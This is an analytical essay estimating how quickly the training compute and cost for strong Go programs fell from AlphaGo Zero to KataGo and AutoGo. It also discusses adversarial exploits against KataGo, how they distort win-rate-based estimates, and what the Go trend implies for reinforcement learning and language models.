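These errors are weak evidence on whether KataGo is superhuman. Husna and Müller didn't give the problems to professionals, and the problems were designed to be unusually difficult. A half-point mistake rarely decides a game against a person, whereas a player who loses a ring can lose over 100 points. The solver test shows that KataGo sometimes chooses the wrong move, even late in the game with a large search.

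### Whether a bot with such a weakness is superhuman

The LessWrong post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* takes one side of the dispute. A strong amateur can learn a simple plan and use it to beat these programs most of the time without a computer's help. The programs also lose through mistakes that hardly any human player would make.

*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* defines a program as "human-robust" if there is no point in any game where a competent person, without knowing what happens next, could take over and reliably get a substantially better result. None of the bots in its experiments meet this standard. An amateur who took over from KataGo at the right moment would capture the small group inside the ring.

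The other side cites KataGo's average strength. It beats professionals in normal games, and players used it heavily for years without discovering how to exploit rings. The adversary needed about a million games to find the attack, playing against a frozen copy of KataGo that it could query at will. No human champion faces an opponent with such access, and a champion who lost this way once would be more careful in the next game. On this view, the attack resembles computer-aided preparation, which is a normal part of professional Go.

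The line between preparation and exploit isn't sharp. Ryan Li, a 4 dan professional, won one of his two games against the vision transformer by playing the Flying Dagger, a notoriously difficult corner sequence that the bot misplayed. Early KataGo networks had the same weakness until Wu added examples to their training. The sequence gave Li an advantage, but he still had to play well for the rest of the game, so most players would call this good Go. Shin Jin-seo's memorised corner sequence against KataGo in 2026 was similar. The cyclic attack is more extreme because the attacker can play badly everywhere else and still win.

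Pelrine's success somewhat weakens the comparison with preparation, since he needed only the idea and some practice. Later networks were harder to beat this way. With one version of the attack, he needed more than 20 attempts to beat the December 2023 KataGo at 512 visits, but with the larger-ring version he won on his third attempt at 4,096 visits.

It also matters whether the weakness is one hard-to-fix bug or a sign of many more. A passage in the LessWrong discussion contrasts a KataGo that needs one or two repairs with one that has a "huge field of miscalibrations". The 2024 results fall between the two. Most new attacks were variants of the ring, which suggests a single bug, but the ring weakness survived every attempt at repair, and the gift attack was of a new kind.

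Superhuman here means winning more than half of even games against the best living professional. The KataGo of 2022 would probably have failed that test if the professional had learned the cyclic attack. The definition therefore has to specify normal play, without known exploits, and a program's resistance to attack has to be measured separately.

Average strength is a fairer standard than resistance to attack for measuring how far training compute has fallen. The evidence that AlphaGo Zero was superhuman is about average strength, and nobody outside DeepMind could try to exploit it. Its successor, AlphaZero, probably had similar weaknesses. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* notes that Finbarr Timbers and colleagues trained an attacker against a close replica of AlphaZero and won 65% of games when the replica used 800 visits per move. Requiring only the new bots to resist attack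 would understate the fall in compute.

### How exploits distort cost estimates

If "superhuman" means that no prepared person can beat the program, then none of the training totals for KataGo, ELF or Leela Zero measures the compute needed for superhuman play. The May 2024 KataGo had used about 41,500 GPU-days of training, or 1.5×10^23 FLOP at 33% utilisation, and still lost most of its games to the larger-ring attack. Nobody is known to have trained a program without such weaknesses, so the compute needed for one is unknown.

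The opposite error is to assume that a challenger trained with little compute is as strong as the bot it beats. An early snapshot of the cyclic adversary won 65% of its games against the patched KataGo at 4,096 visits, well above the 55% that a 400-game test requires. It had trained for 750 GPU-days, or about 2.7×10^21 FLOP. Judged by win rate alone, it would appear to be a superhuman program trained with 1/120 of the compute of AlphaGo Zero's 40-day run, but it plays like a beginner. The pass adversary would appear to match a professional-level network after only 7×10^19 FLOP.

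Both of those cases are easy to catch, but a decent bot that sometimes uses an exploit is harder to detect. Suppose a challenger wins a quarter of its games against the reference opponent through an exploit and 40% of the rest through normal play. Its win rate is then 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.40 = 55%, so it looks 35 Elo points stronger than its opponent when it is 70 points weaker in normal play. If ten times the training compute adds 500 points, as in Hex, this 105-point error overstates the compute saving by a factor of 1.6. If it adds 220 points, as in Connect Four, the factor is 3.

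### A checklist

One of the best tests is to vary how much the opponent searches and measure how the winning bot's lead changes. Raising KataGo's search from 4,096 to ten million visits, about 11 doublings, cut the cyclic adversary's lead from roughly 620 Elo points to 160. KataGo therefore gained only about 40 points per doubling, compared with 150 to 200 in normal games between bots, although very large searches bring smaller gains. A much steeper fall is also suspicious. The separately trained attack on the nine-round KataGo won 81% of games at 512 visits and 4% at 4,096, a drop of about 800 points in three doublings.

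Very large final margins can also suggest an exploit. In ten randomly chosen games between the December 2023 KataGo and a cyclic adversary, the adversary won three by between 116 and 134 points and lost seven by between 184 and 282. Two strong, evenly matched players would rarely produce such scores.

Games against people take longer to collect, but they can settle whether a bot is strong or has found an exploit. The cyclic adversary played more than 2,300 games on KGS and stayed near 17 kyu. The vision transformer played 1,000 ranked games there, often giving several handicap stones, and reached ninth place on the server. It also won two of three games against professionals.

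| Check | What a strong bot should show | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Several bots from unrelated training runs | Win rates close to those that Elo ratings predict | Success against the reference opponent only |
| Games against people | A high server rank, then wins against professionals | Losses to amateurs |
| Scoring | The same winner after both sides capture all dead stones and a second program scores the board | A different winner |
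| How games end | Normal passes, with resignation off in a sample of games | Early passes, or many games at the move limit |
| Opponent's search | A steady decline in win rate as the opponent searches more | Almost no decline, or a sudden collapse |
| Access to the opponent | Wins without consulting the opponent's network during play | Wins that depend on consulting it |
| Game records | Leads that build up through normal play | Repeated shapes, huge margins, or sudden reversals from a 99% estimate |

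Reading the game records should come first, since it requires no new games. A strong player could examine 20 randomly chosen wins from AutoGo's 80 against KataGo. If none relied on an exploit, exploits would probably account for less than about 14% of its wins, with 95% confidence.

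## Working out how fast the cost has fallen

A cost reduction becomes a rate once it is spread over time. The halving time is the average time in which the cost fell by half:

$$\text{halving time} = \frac{\text{elapsed time}}{\log_2(\text{old cost} \div \text{new cost})}$$

The number of halvings is the base-2 logarithm of the factor by which the required training compute fell. If the compute fell to an eighth in a year, it halved three times, so the halving time is four months.

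DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero in October 2017. KataGo finished its 19-day run 20 months later, in June 2019, and AutoGo played its match against KataGo 102 months after AlphaGo Zero, in April 2026.

### In device-hours

The usual totals are 464,000 device-hours for AlphaGo Zero, 12,000 for KataGo and 3,000 for AutoGo. From AlphaGo Zero to KataGo, that is a 39-fold fall:

$$\frac{20}{\log_2(464{,}000 / 12{,}000)} = \frac{20}{5.27} \approx 3.8 \text{ months}$$

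From AlphaGo Zero to AutoGo, it is a 155-fold fall:

$$\frac{102}{\log_2(464{,}000 / 3{,}000)} = \frac{102}{7.27} \approx 14 \text{ months}$$

The 14-month halving time is an average over two very different periods. Device-hours fell 39-fold in the 20 months before KataGo but only fourfold in the 82 months after it, a halving every 41 months.

Both results also rely on a doubtful estimate of AlphaGo Zero's compute. *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* assumes four TPUs per self-play game, but one is more likely. With one TPU per game, the three-day run would have taken about 115,000 TPU-hours. The fall to KataGo is then 9.6-fold, with a halving time of 6.1 months, and the fall to AutoGo is 38-fold, with a halving time of 19 months. Dividing the baseline by four removes two halvings from each result, which matters more for KataGo because it had only about five.

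The same page gives a cost of $35.4 million for the 40-day run, which is 5.4 million TPU-hours at its price of $6.50 per TPU-hour. With that run as the baseline, KataGo's halving time would be 2.3 months, or 2.9 months assuming one TPU per game. But no published result shows that the 2019 KataGo was as strong as the 40-day AlphaGo Zero.

### In FLOP

Counting operations means we don't need to know how many chips each game used. Training the three-day AlphaGo Zero took 2.7×10^22 FLOP and training KataGo took about 2×10^21, which is 13.5 times less, so the halving time is 5.3 months. If that ratio is off by up to a factor of two in either direction, the halving time is between 4.2 and 7.3 months.

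The two totals must also count the same work. Epoch AI's table of large training clusters lists AlphaZero at 1.1×10^20 FLOP. Learning from its 700,000 batches of 4,096 positions would take a similar amount, 1.4×10^20 FLOP, so the listed figure apparently leaves out self-play. Epoch AI's figure for AlphaGo Zero, 3.4×10^23 FLOP, includes self-play. Comparing the two figures would imply that compute fell 3,000-fold in the seven weeks between the two papers, halving about every four days.

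### In dollars

If each game used one TPU, AlphaGo Zero's three-day run would have cost about $750,000 to rent. KataGo's 12,300 V100-hours would have cost about $31,000 at $2.50 an hour, roughly what large cloud providers charged in 2019. AutoGo's final run cost $3,000. Measured from AlphaGo Zero, the price fell 24-fold by KataGo, halving every 4.4 months, and 250-fold by AutoGo, halving every 13 months.

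These are prices for an outside customer. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* warns that what technology companies pay internally can be very different. This may apply to DeepMind, because its parent company makes the TPUs.

Dollar costs also reflect several kinds of progress. OpenAI points out that they depend on algorithms, hardware, how fully a run uses that hardware, and cloud infrastructure. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) gives an extreme example from image recognition. Contest entrants cut the price of training a model to a set accuracy 184-fold, to $12.60, in about a year. The FLOP needed to reach that accuracy had fallen only tenfold in four years.

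### Separating hardware from algorithms

The next table compares the chips. For AutoGo's cards, the speed in use assumes 33% utilisation.

| Chip | Program | Peak FLOP per second | Speed in use | Price per hour | FLOP per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-generation TPU | AlphaGo Zero | 9.2×10^13 | 6.5×10^13 | $6.50 | 3.6×10^16 |
| V100 | KataGo, 2019 | 1.25×10^14 | 4.5×10^13 | $2.50 | 6.5×10^16 |
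| RTX 6000 Ada and PRO 6000 | AutoGo | 3.6–5×10^14 | 1.2–1.7×10^14 | $1 | 4–6×10^17 |

(The TPU price is the least certain entry, because Google charged it for a board with four newer chips.)

#### From AlphaGo Zero to KataGo

KataGo did not benefit from faster chips. Going by the speeds in use, a TPU did about 1.4 times as much work per hour as one of KataGo's V100s. Tian and colleagues also found the TPU faster. *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) rates a first-generation TPU as roughly equal at inference to a Titan V, which has the same chip design as the V100.

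The 39-fold fall in device-hours therefore breaks down into three factors. The assumption of four TPUs per game contributes a factor of 4, the saving in FLOP contributes 13.5, and the slower chips take back about 30%:

$$4 \times 13.5 \times 0.7 \approx 38$$

ELF and KataGo allow a cleaner comparison because both trained on V100s. ELF used 53 times as many GPU-hours as KataGo. To remove differences in hardware and engineering, Wu also compared their network evaluations, weighted by network size, and found a factor of about 50. The close agreement suggests that KataGo's advantage didn't come from keeping its GPUs busier.

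Not all of a saving in FLOP comes from better algorithms. KataGo's June 2019 run surpassed its February run after about 95 GPU-days, compared with at most 245 for the February run. That is a saving of up to 2.6-fold in four months, or a halving time of about three months, but Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* attributes the improvement to major bug fixes and minor optimisations. Bug fixes lower the FLOP total as new techniques do, but other developers can learn much less from them.

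#### From KataGo to AutoGo

AutoGo used a quarter of KataGo's GPU-hours, but its GPUs were so much faster that the two FLOP totals are similar if both programs had the same utilisation. AutoGo's utilisation is unknown. Its FLOP total would also be a quarter of KataGo's if its GPUs ran at only 9–13% of their peak, which is possible given its small networks and simple training loop. At 50% utilisation, AutoGo would have used about as many FLOP as KataGo or up to a third more. The fall in GPU-hours is therefore not evidence that AutoGo used fewer FLOP. Even if it did, the reduction would be hard to interpret because AutoGo trained against KataGo's networks.

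The price of training fell tenfold from KataGo to AutoGo. It fell further than the number of GPU-hours because each GPU-hour also became 2.5 times cheaper. A dollar bought seven to nine times as many FLOP for AutoGo as for KataGo, which accounts for most of the fall in price. Before KataGo, the price fell 24-fold, mostly because training used 13.5 times fewer FLOP, while the price per FLOP fell only 1.8-fold.

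### Hernandez and Brown's estimate for Go

Hernandez and Brown made an earlier estimate of this kind for Go. They compared the FLOP that different programs needed to reach the same performance. They estimated that AlphaZero reached AlphaGo Zero's level a year later with an eighth of the compute, which is equivalent to the compute needed halving every four months.

The calculation has two inputs. OpenAI's *AI and Compute* implies that AlphaZero's whole training run took 4.4 times less compute than AlphaGo Zero's. AlphaZero also needed only 390,000 of its 700,000 training steps to match AlphaGo Zero, so

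$$4.4 \times \frac{700{,}000}{390{,}000} \approx 8$$

OpenAI's compute figure fits only the 40-day run of AlphaGo Zero, but AlphaZero's published learning curves compare it with the weaker three-day version. The estimate therefore seems to divide the compute used to train the 40-day version by the compute needed to match the three-day version.

The eightfold reduction disappears if the baseline is the three-day run, because the 40-day run took 12 times as much compute. The factor of 8 becomes 8/12, or 0.67, so AlphaZero needed 1.5 times as much compute as the three-day AlphaGo Zero run. The operation counts give a slightly better result for AlphaZero. Its 34-hour run took 4.0–5.4×10^22 FLOP, and 390/700 of that is 2.2–3.0×10^22, about the same as the 2.7×10^22 for the three-day run.

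The figure of 390,000 steps may also come from the wrong run. Hernandez and Brown cite the final AlphaZero paper, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues), which reports a 13-day Go run. That run took more compute than the 40-day AlphaGo Zero, so the 4.4-fold decrease can describe only the 34-hour run in the 2017 preprint by Silver and colleagues. Both runs had 700,000 steps, but the 13-day run played about 200 games per step and the 34-hour run played 30. If the 390,000 steps come from the 13-day run, AlphaZero took about 2×10^23 FLOP to match the three-day AlphaGo Zero, which is seven times as much compute as the three-day run used.

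The two runs also show how much a team's choices can affect the compute needed to reach a given level of play. AlphaZero passed AlphaGo Lee after 8 hours in the preprint and after 30 hours in the final paper, on the same number of self-play TPUs. Assuming a steady pace of play, the runs used 1.3×10^22 and 3.5×10^22 FLOP to get there. The later run needed almost three times as much compute, presumably because DeepMind chose its settings for final strength rather than speed.

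The elapsed time is also a doubtful basis for a rate. The preprint came out seven weeks after the AlphaGo Zero paper, so an eightfold saving, if real, would mean that the compute needed halved about every 16 days. Hernandez and Brown put their Go figures in a different regime from their longer trends, because the Go figures cover a short period and mostly reflect one research group's work.

### How much the answer depends on the choices

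If a team trains its model well past the target performance, later models look more efficient than they are. Hernandez and Brown found this with AlexNet, their image-recognition baseline, which had nearly reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data. Stopping it there would have lowered their measured reduction in compute from 44-fold to 30-fold. The problem is more serious for AlphaGo Zero's 40-day run. According to Epoch AI, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero used over ten times as much compute as any earlier model, and DeepMind had no need to stop as soon as the program became superhuman.

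The table starts with a central case and then varies one choice at a time, except that the AutoGo rows also repeat the comparison in several units. The dollar figures assume one TPU per game.

| Choice varied | Comparison | Fall in cost | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central case | Three-day AlphaGo Zero to KataGo's final 2019 network, in FLOP | 13.5× | 5.3 months |
| Bar | AlphaGo Zero's first 36 hours to KataGo's first week, in FLOP | 22× | 4.5 months |
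| Bar | A program without known kinds of exploit | Unknown | None |
| Baseline | 40-day AlphaGo Zero to KataGo, in FLOP | 160× | 2.7 months |
| Baseline | AlphaZero's 34-hour run to KataGo, in FLOP | 20–25× | 4 months |
| Baseline | ELF OpenGo to KataGo, in FLOP | 30–45× | About a month at most |
| Unit | Device-hours, four TPUs per game | 39× | 3.8 months |
| Unit | Device-hours, one TPU per game | 9.6× | 6.1 months |
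| Unit | Dollars | 24× | 4.4 months |
| Starting point | AutoGo, in device-hours, four TPUs per game | 155× | 14 months |
| Starting point | AutoGo, in device-hours, one TPU per game | 38× | 19 months |
| Starting point | AutoGo, in FLOP | 15–21× | 23–26 months |
| Starting point | AutoGo, in dollars | 250× | 13 months |
| Starting point | AutoGo plus the roughly 10^23 FLOP behind KataGo's recent networks | Cost rises about fourfold | None |

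The row for AlphaGo Zero's first 36 hours uses a low standard of play, roughly the level of AlphaGo Lee, and depends on KataGo using a large search during play. The ELF row covers too little time to show a trend. ELF's paper and KataGo's long run both date from the first half of 2019, so the large reduction in compute reflects the difference between the two projects.

The average halving time also depends on the end date. No published from-scratch run since June 2019 has reached the same strength with a demonstrably lower FLOP total. Liu and Wang's QZero, from January 2026, may have used less compute than KataGo, but it is well below professional level. If the 2019 result is still the record in December 2026, the same 13.5-fold fall covers 110 months, and the average halving time is 29 months. The true halving time is probably shorter, because KataGo's methods and networks have improved since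 2019, and few people have a reason to repeat the full training when they can download the trained networks.

Between 2017 and 2019, the compute needed to train a very strong Go program from scratch fell with a halving time of well under a year, for every choice that gives a measurable result. Even the comparison least favourable to KataGo, which sets AlphaGo Zero's first 36 hours against the highest estimate for KataGo's whole run, gives a 4.6-fold reduction and a halving time of nine months. Faster chips don't explain the fall. The decline slowed after 2019 in every unit, though the only evidence for this slowdown is AutoGo.

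The more precise rates depend heavily on particular assumptions. A halving time of four months in device-hours depends on assuming four TPUs per game, and one below three months depends on using either the 40-day baseline or the comparison with ELF. The 14-month figure is based on four TPUs per game, with an hour on a 2026 GPU treated as equal to an hour on a 2016 TPU and AutoGo counted as if it had trained from scratch. AutoGo is the only 2026 program available for calculating a rate.

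## What the trend says about progress in reinforcement learning

AlphaGo Zero and KataGo both use reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by acting and learning from the results. The training compute needed for very strong Go fell about 13.5-fold in the 20 months between them. This drop in a single game does not establish that reinforcement learning algorithms in general were improving at about that rate.

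The fall in training compute shows how fast reinforcement learning has progressed only if it came from better algorithms rather than a wasteful first run, if those algorithms also work outside Go, and if a handful of projects is enough to establish a typical rate. Compute would also have to have fallen by the same factor at other levels of play.

### Waste in the first run

Jang argues that a team doing something for the first time cares more about getting a working result quickly than about saving compute. He sees the same in robotics today, where the compute used for different models follows no clear trend. By contrast, developers of the largest language models spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a run, so they have to economise.

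OpenAI Five, the program that beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in April 2019, shows how large this effect can be. It had used 770 petaflop/s-days of learning compute by then, according to Berner and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*. During that run the team had repeatedly altered the network and carried on training. It then trained a new network from scratch with the final design, which took 150 petaflop/s-days. The fivefold saving needed nothing that the team hadn't worked out the first time. (Both figures leave out the compute for playing the games, which was most of the total, and the team warns that the first one is rough.)

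Small changes in training settings can matter almost as much. When Hernandez and Brown made the learning rate fall more smoothly in their image-recognition runs, the compute needed to reach the target accuracy often dropped by a factor of two to four, though the final accuracy barely changed.

DeepMind could probably have made many of KataGo's compute reductions in 2017. Smaller searches and a smaller starting network required no new theory. On a logarithmic scale, about a third of the gain measured in Wu's ablations comes from predicting the opponent's reply and giving the network facts such as liberties, ideas that Go researchers had published by 2016. Another 44% comes from global pooling and the ownership and score targets, for which Wu cites similar work from 2018. Only the remaining quarter comes from techniques he presents as new, which vary the number of visits per move and force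 some playouts before pruning them.

Wu's experiments established whether several known ideas help in self-play, which a team can't know without testing them. This is real progress, but it depends on having untried ideas left to test, so it may not continue at the same rate.

Measuring from AlphaGo Zero also leaves out the earlier progress that made the program possible. Hernandez and Brown guess that scaling up DQN, DeepMind's earlier program for Atari video games, to AlphaGo's level could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute. If they are right, the fall in compute since 2017 understates how much the algorithms have improved.

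### What carries over from Go

Go is unusually convenient for reinforcement learning. A program can copy any position, try a move and take it back, and it can score a finished game exactly. It chooses from at most 362 moves and always has an opponent of its own strength. A robot learning in the real world has none of these advantages. *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (Dorner, 2021) points out that real-world experience is slow and expensive to collect.

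Not every KataGo technique worked well in chess, even though chess shares Go's advantages. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, Bertil Braun describes searching a quarter of moves with 600 visits and the rest with 150, and using only the larger searches as the main policy targets. The smaller searches accounted for 43% of the search work. In Go, the benefit of this scheme is that more games get finished. Chess games are shorter and their outcomes often clearer, and Braun found no sign that the extra games made up for the lost training positions. The scheme also wasted GPU capacity. In one test, once the smaller searches had finished, the remaining ones filled only 86 of the 320 places in a batch. Braun went back to one search size for all recorded moves.

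Reusing stored evaluations, which typically saves KataGo 20–50% of its work, also failed to carry over to chess. Braun's cache found a match less than 1% of the time, partly because chess positions that look identical can differ in castling rights or move counts. He did keep forced playouts with pruning, as well as a later KataGo method that trains more often on positions where the search result differed from the network's prediction.

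In the ablations, KataGo's general techniques together reduced the training compute needed by a factor of 3.6. Without varying the number of search visits per move, the factor drops to 2.6, and the remaining techniques may not help as much in another game.

Extra prediction targets have a better record outside board games. Dorner finds them in several of the most efficient programs for controlling simulated robots from images. Those programs learned to compress or reconstruct the images alongside the main task, much as KataGo learns to predict who will own each point.

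### One target per move, or one reward per answer

The main difference between reinforcement learning in Go and current reinforcement learning for language models is the feedback the program learns from. AlphaGo Zero's search gives the network a target for every move. A language model typically writes a whole answer, which can run to more than 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), before a checker marks it right or wrong. Training then raises or lowers the probability of the answer as a whole, because the reward doesn't show which steps mattered.

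Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Jang, compares learning signals in bits. If a model succeeds with probability *p*, one right-or-wrong reward carries on average

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of information. That is one bit if the model succeeds half the time, 0.08 bits if it succeeds 1% of the time, and 0.0002 bits if it succeeds once in 100,000 attempts. Showing the model the correct answer would instead supply −log₂ *p* bits, or about 17 in the last case.

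Self-play keeps Go near the top of this curve. Because both players are equally strong, each wins about half its games from the start, and every result carries close to one bit. The search also provides training targets for individual moves. In the earlier example of a 1,600-visit search, the target for a single move in a 200-move game also carries about one bit. Most searches change the move probabilities less than that, and some of the changes are mistakes, but a game's searches can still supply far more information than its result.

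Tree search doesn't fit language models well. The search formula compares how often the program has visited each move, but a language model almost never produces the same line of reasoning twice, so the counts would be of little use. Half-finished reasoning is also harder to evaluate than a half-finished Go game. Google researchers tried tree search for reasoning in 2023 or 2024, and Jang considers it still an open question whether it can work. He thinks some kind of look-ahead may return, and that it suits mathematics, with its stricter logic, better than, say, a business negotiation.

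KataGo's methods for reducing search compute are therefore of little direct use to language models. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that reinforcement learning began to work on these models partly because they had already learned enough from text to earn some reward from the start. That is closer to a warm start than to AlphaGo Zero's training, which began from random play.

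### Few projects, and less effort after 2020

The fast Go trend is based on two programs, an inefficient first attempt and the most efficient successor anyone had built. Such a comparison tends to give a high rate of improvement.

The slow trend since 2019 isn't typical either. Few groups have had a reason to train a strong Go bot from scratch, and when Jang began his project, he knew of no major open-source one after KataGo. KataGo's developers used their compute to make it stronger. According to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, KataGo's 2022 networks had trained for over 15,000 GPU-days, about 30 times as many as the 2019 run.

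The slowdown in Go is only weak evidence that the ideas have run out, because little work has gone into making Go training more efficient since 2020. Efficiency gains can take a lot of labour. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI systems, studied the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It estimates that each further 1% improvement takes very roughly $2,500 of human labour. At that rate, halving the training time would take about 70 such steps and $170,000, and the later steps would probably cost more.

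Progress can also stall and resume. Dorner found only marginal gains on Atari games for more than a year and a half around 2016, followed by rapid gains once researchers had a new method to build on.

Extending the early Go rate very far would be a mistake. If the compute had kept halving every 5.3 months after June 2019, training a superhuman network would take about 1.5×10^16 FLOP by December 2026. That is enough for 13 self-play games at the final network size and average search of the 2019 KataGo.

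### Measured rates in other fields

Other fields have longer records. Hernandez and Brown measured image recognition and translation, and Dorner covered video games and simulated robots.

Several sources estimate progress in language models. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues fitted a statistical model to hundreds of published systems (*Algorithmic progress in language models*, 2024). Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues ran small experiments and extended the results to larger runs (*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, 2025). Patel and Han trained small models with the public methods and data of different years (*pretraining progress is mostly data*, Dwarkesh Podcast, 2026). In Epoch AI's newsletter, Anson Ho also gives a best guess that covers all stages of training.

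| Task | What fell | Period | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition at AlexNet's level | Training FLOP (44-fold) | 2012–2019 | 16 months |
| Machine translation | Training FLOP (61-fold) | Three years | 6 months |
| 57 Atari games | Game frames | 2015–2020 | 10–18 months |
| Simulated robots, from exact positions | Samples | Up to 2020 | 5–24 months |
| Simulated robots, from images | Samples | 2018–2020 | 4–9 months |
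| Language models, Ho and colleagues | Training FLOP | 2012–2023 | 8 months |
| Language models, Gundlach and colleagues | Training FLOP | 2012–2023 | 11 months |
| Small language models, Patel and Han | Training FLOP | 2019–2025 | 18 months |
| Language models, Anson Ho's best guess | Training FLOP | Recent years | 4 months (2–12) |

Go's central figure of 5.3 months is at the fast end of this range. But the rows for Atari and simulated robots measure experience, not compute, and a program can get by with less experience by computing more with each sample. Dorner describes how researchers made Rainbow, an Atari program from 2017, over ten times more sample-efficient just by changing its settings, mainly to update its network more often per frame. Updates per frame rose as much as 32-fold in one case, so the change may not have saved any compute.

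The language-model estimates disagree too much to confirm or refute a rate for Go. Anson Ho's guess is equivalent to a tenfold gain every year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) estimates that improvements in the core learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the transformer, have probably given less than a tenfold gain in total. Part of the disagreement is about data. At the largest compute budget that Patel and Han tested, six years of progress gave a 12-fold gain from better text and only a 3.7-fold gain from better model designs and training methods.

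Self-play Go has no outside text to improve, so its fall in training compute is a purer measure of better methods than a similar fall for language models. But much of KataGo's gain came from better data, which it generated itself by choosing where to search and recording more about each finished game.

### Gains that grow with scale

Most of these rates treat an algorithmic improvement as a fixed multiplier, but Gundlach and colleagues found that some multipliers grow with the size of the training run. Transformers needed 7.9 times less compute than LSTMs, an older network design, to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times less to reach a higher one. Extrapolating the trend to the training runs of 2023 gives a factor in the hundreds.

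In one reconstruction, efficiency improved 3,360-fold by 2023. The transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of data, two changes whose benefit grows with scale, account for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. Ho and colleagues had credited the transformer with only about a fifth of the gains. However, the larger efficiency estimates depend on a very long extrapolation. Anson Ho notes that the LSTM experiments used less than 10^17 FLOP, and the result is sensitive to small errors in the fitted trend.

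If efficiency gains grow with scale, the measured rate of progress depends on which design is the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that as models with the same modern design get larger, their efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by 63% a year without any new invention, while their advantage over an ordinary transformer doesn't grow at all.

The compute that a new Go method saves can vary with playing strength in the same way. Suppose the new method needs a tenth of the old method's compute to reach some rating, and that each further tenfold increase in compute adds 500 Elo points with the new method and 400 with the old. Gaining another 1,000 points then takes 100 times as much compute with the new method and 316 times as much with the old, so the saving grows from 10-fold to 32-fold. If the new method instead gained 400 points per tenfold increase and the old one 500, the saving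 would shrink to about threefold.

The evidence is mixed on whether KataGo's compute saving grows or shrinks as programs get stronger. Three of the techniques Wu tested helped more as the runs went on, yet KataGo's advantage over Leela Zero shrank as both got stronger. The 13.5-fold figure applies at about the strength of the three-day AlphaGo Zero, and the saving could be much larger or smaller for a program as strong as the 40-day version.

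Gundlach and colleagues also found that improvements overlap. The ones they tested gave a 7.9-fold gain together, less than the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying their separate gains. KataGo's techniques may overlap in the same way.

Nobody has cleanly measured progress in reinforcement learning on language models. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* says the gains probably grow with scale, because small models succeed too rarely to learn much and level off sooner.

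### Training a model and using one

The price of using a language model of a given quality has also been falling quickly, but that is a different trend. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes it mostly to distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. The small model costs little to run and takes little compute to train, not counting the compute used for the larger model. In an example from Epoch AI's newsletter, DistilBERT kept 97% of the performance of the language model BERT with 3% of its training compute. AutoGo's low total likewise leaves out KataGo's compute.

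The compute needed to train a model and the compute needed to run it can still fall at similar rates. Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed to run an image classifier at AlexNet's level fell 18-fold in five years, halving every 15 months, while the compute needed to train one halved every 16 months.

### Go as a guide to repeating other first achievements

Go may be a useful guide because large falls in training compute or cost are common after a first success. OpenAI cut the compute needed to train its Dota 2 system fivefold within months. The language model GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, and the nanochat project now matches it for $73, a 600-fold fall in seven years. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* roughly splits this into 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 2.5-fold from using the hardware better, 5-fold from learning algorithms and 8-fold from data. Algorithms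 and data together would then account for a 40-fold fall, which is equivalent to halving the cost about every 16 months.

Go is in some ways better evidence than either, because KataGo learned from scratch and its chips were no faster than DeepMind's. Within two years, an estimate of the compute needed for superhuman Go based on AlphaGo Zero would have been too high by a factor of ten or more.

The argument against expecting similar savings elsewhere is that KataGo had unusually favourable conditions. DeepMind had published its method and many of the settings, and had had little reason to save compute itself. Go also takes little compute to simulate and can be scored exactly. Today's largest training runs are so expensive that their developers already look for savings, which leaves less waste for later projects to remove, and companies often keep their methods secret. Where progress depends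 on scale, a later project with little compute may also miss much of the gain.

The fall in training compute for Go is a reasonable guide to other tasks that a computer can simulate and check, if the first team publishes a working method and hasn't tried to save compute. A tenfold fall within two or three years would not be surprising for such tasks. For a household robot, or a language model that takes days to finish one task, Go suggests little more than that the second success will need less compute than the first.
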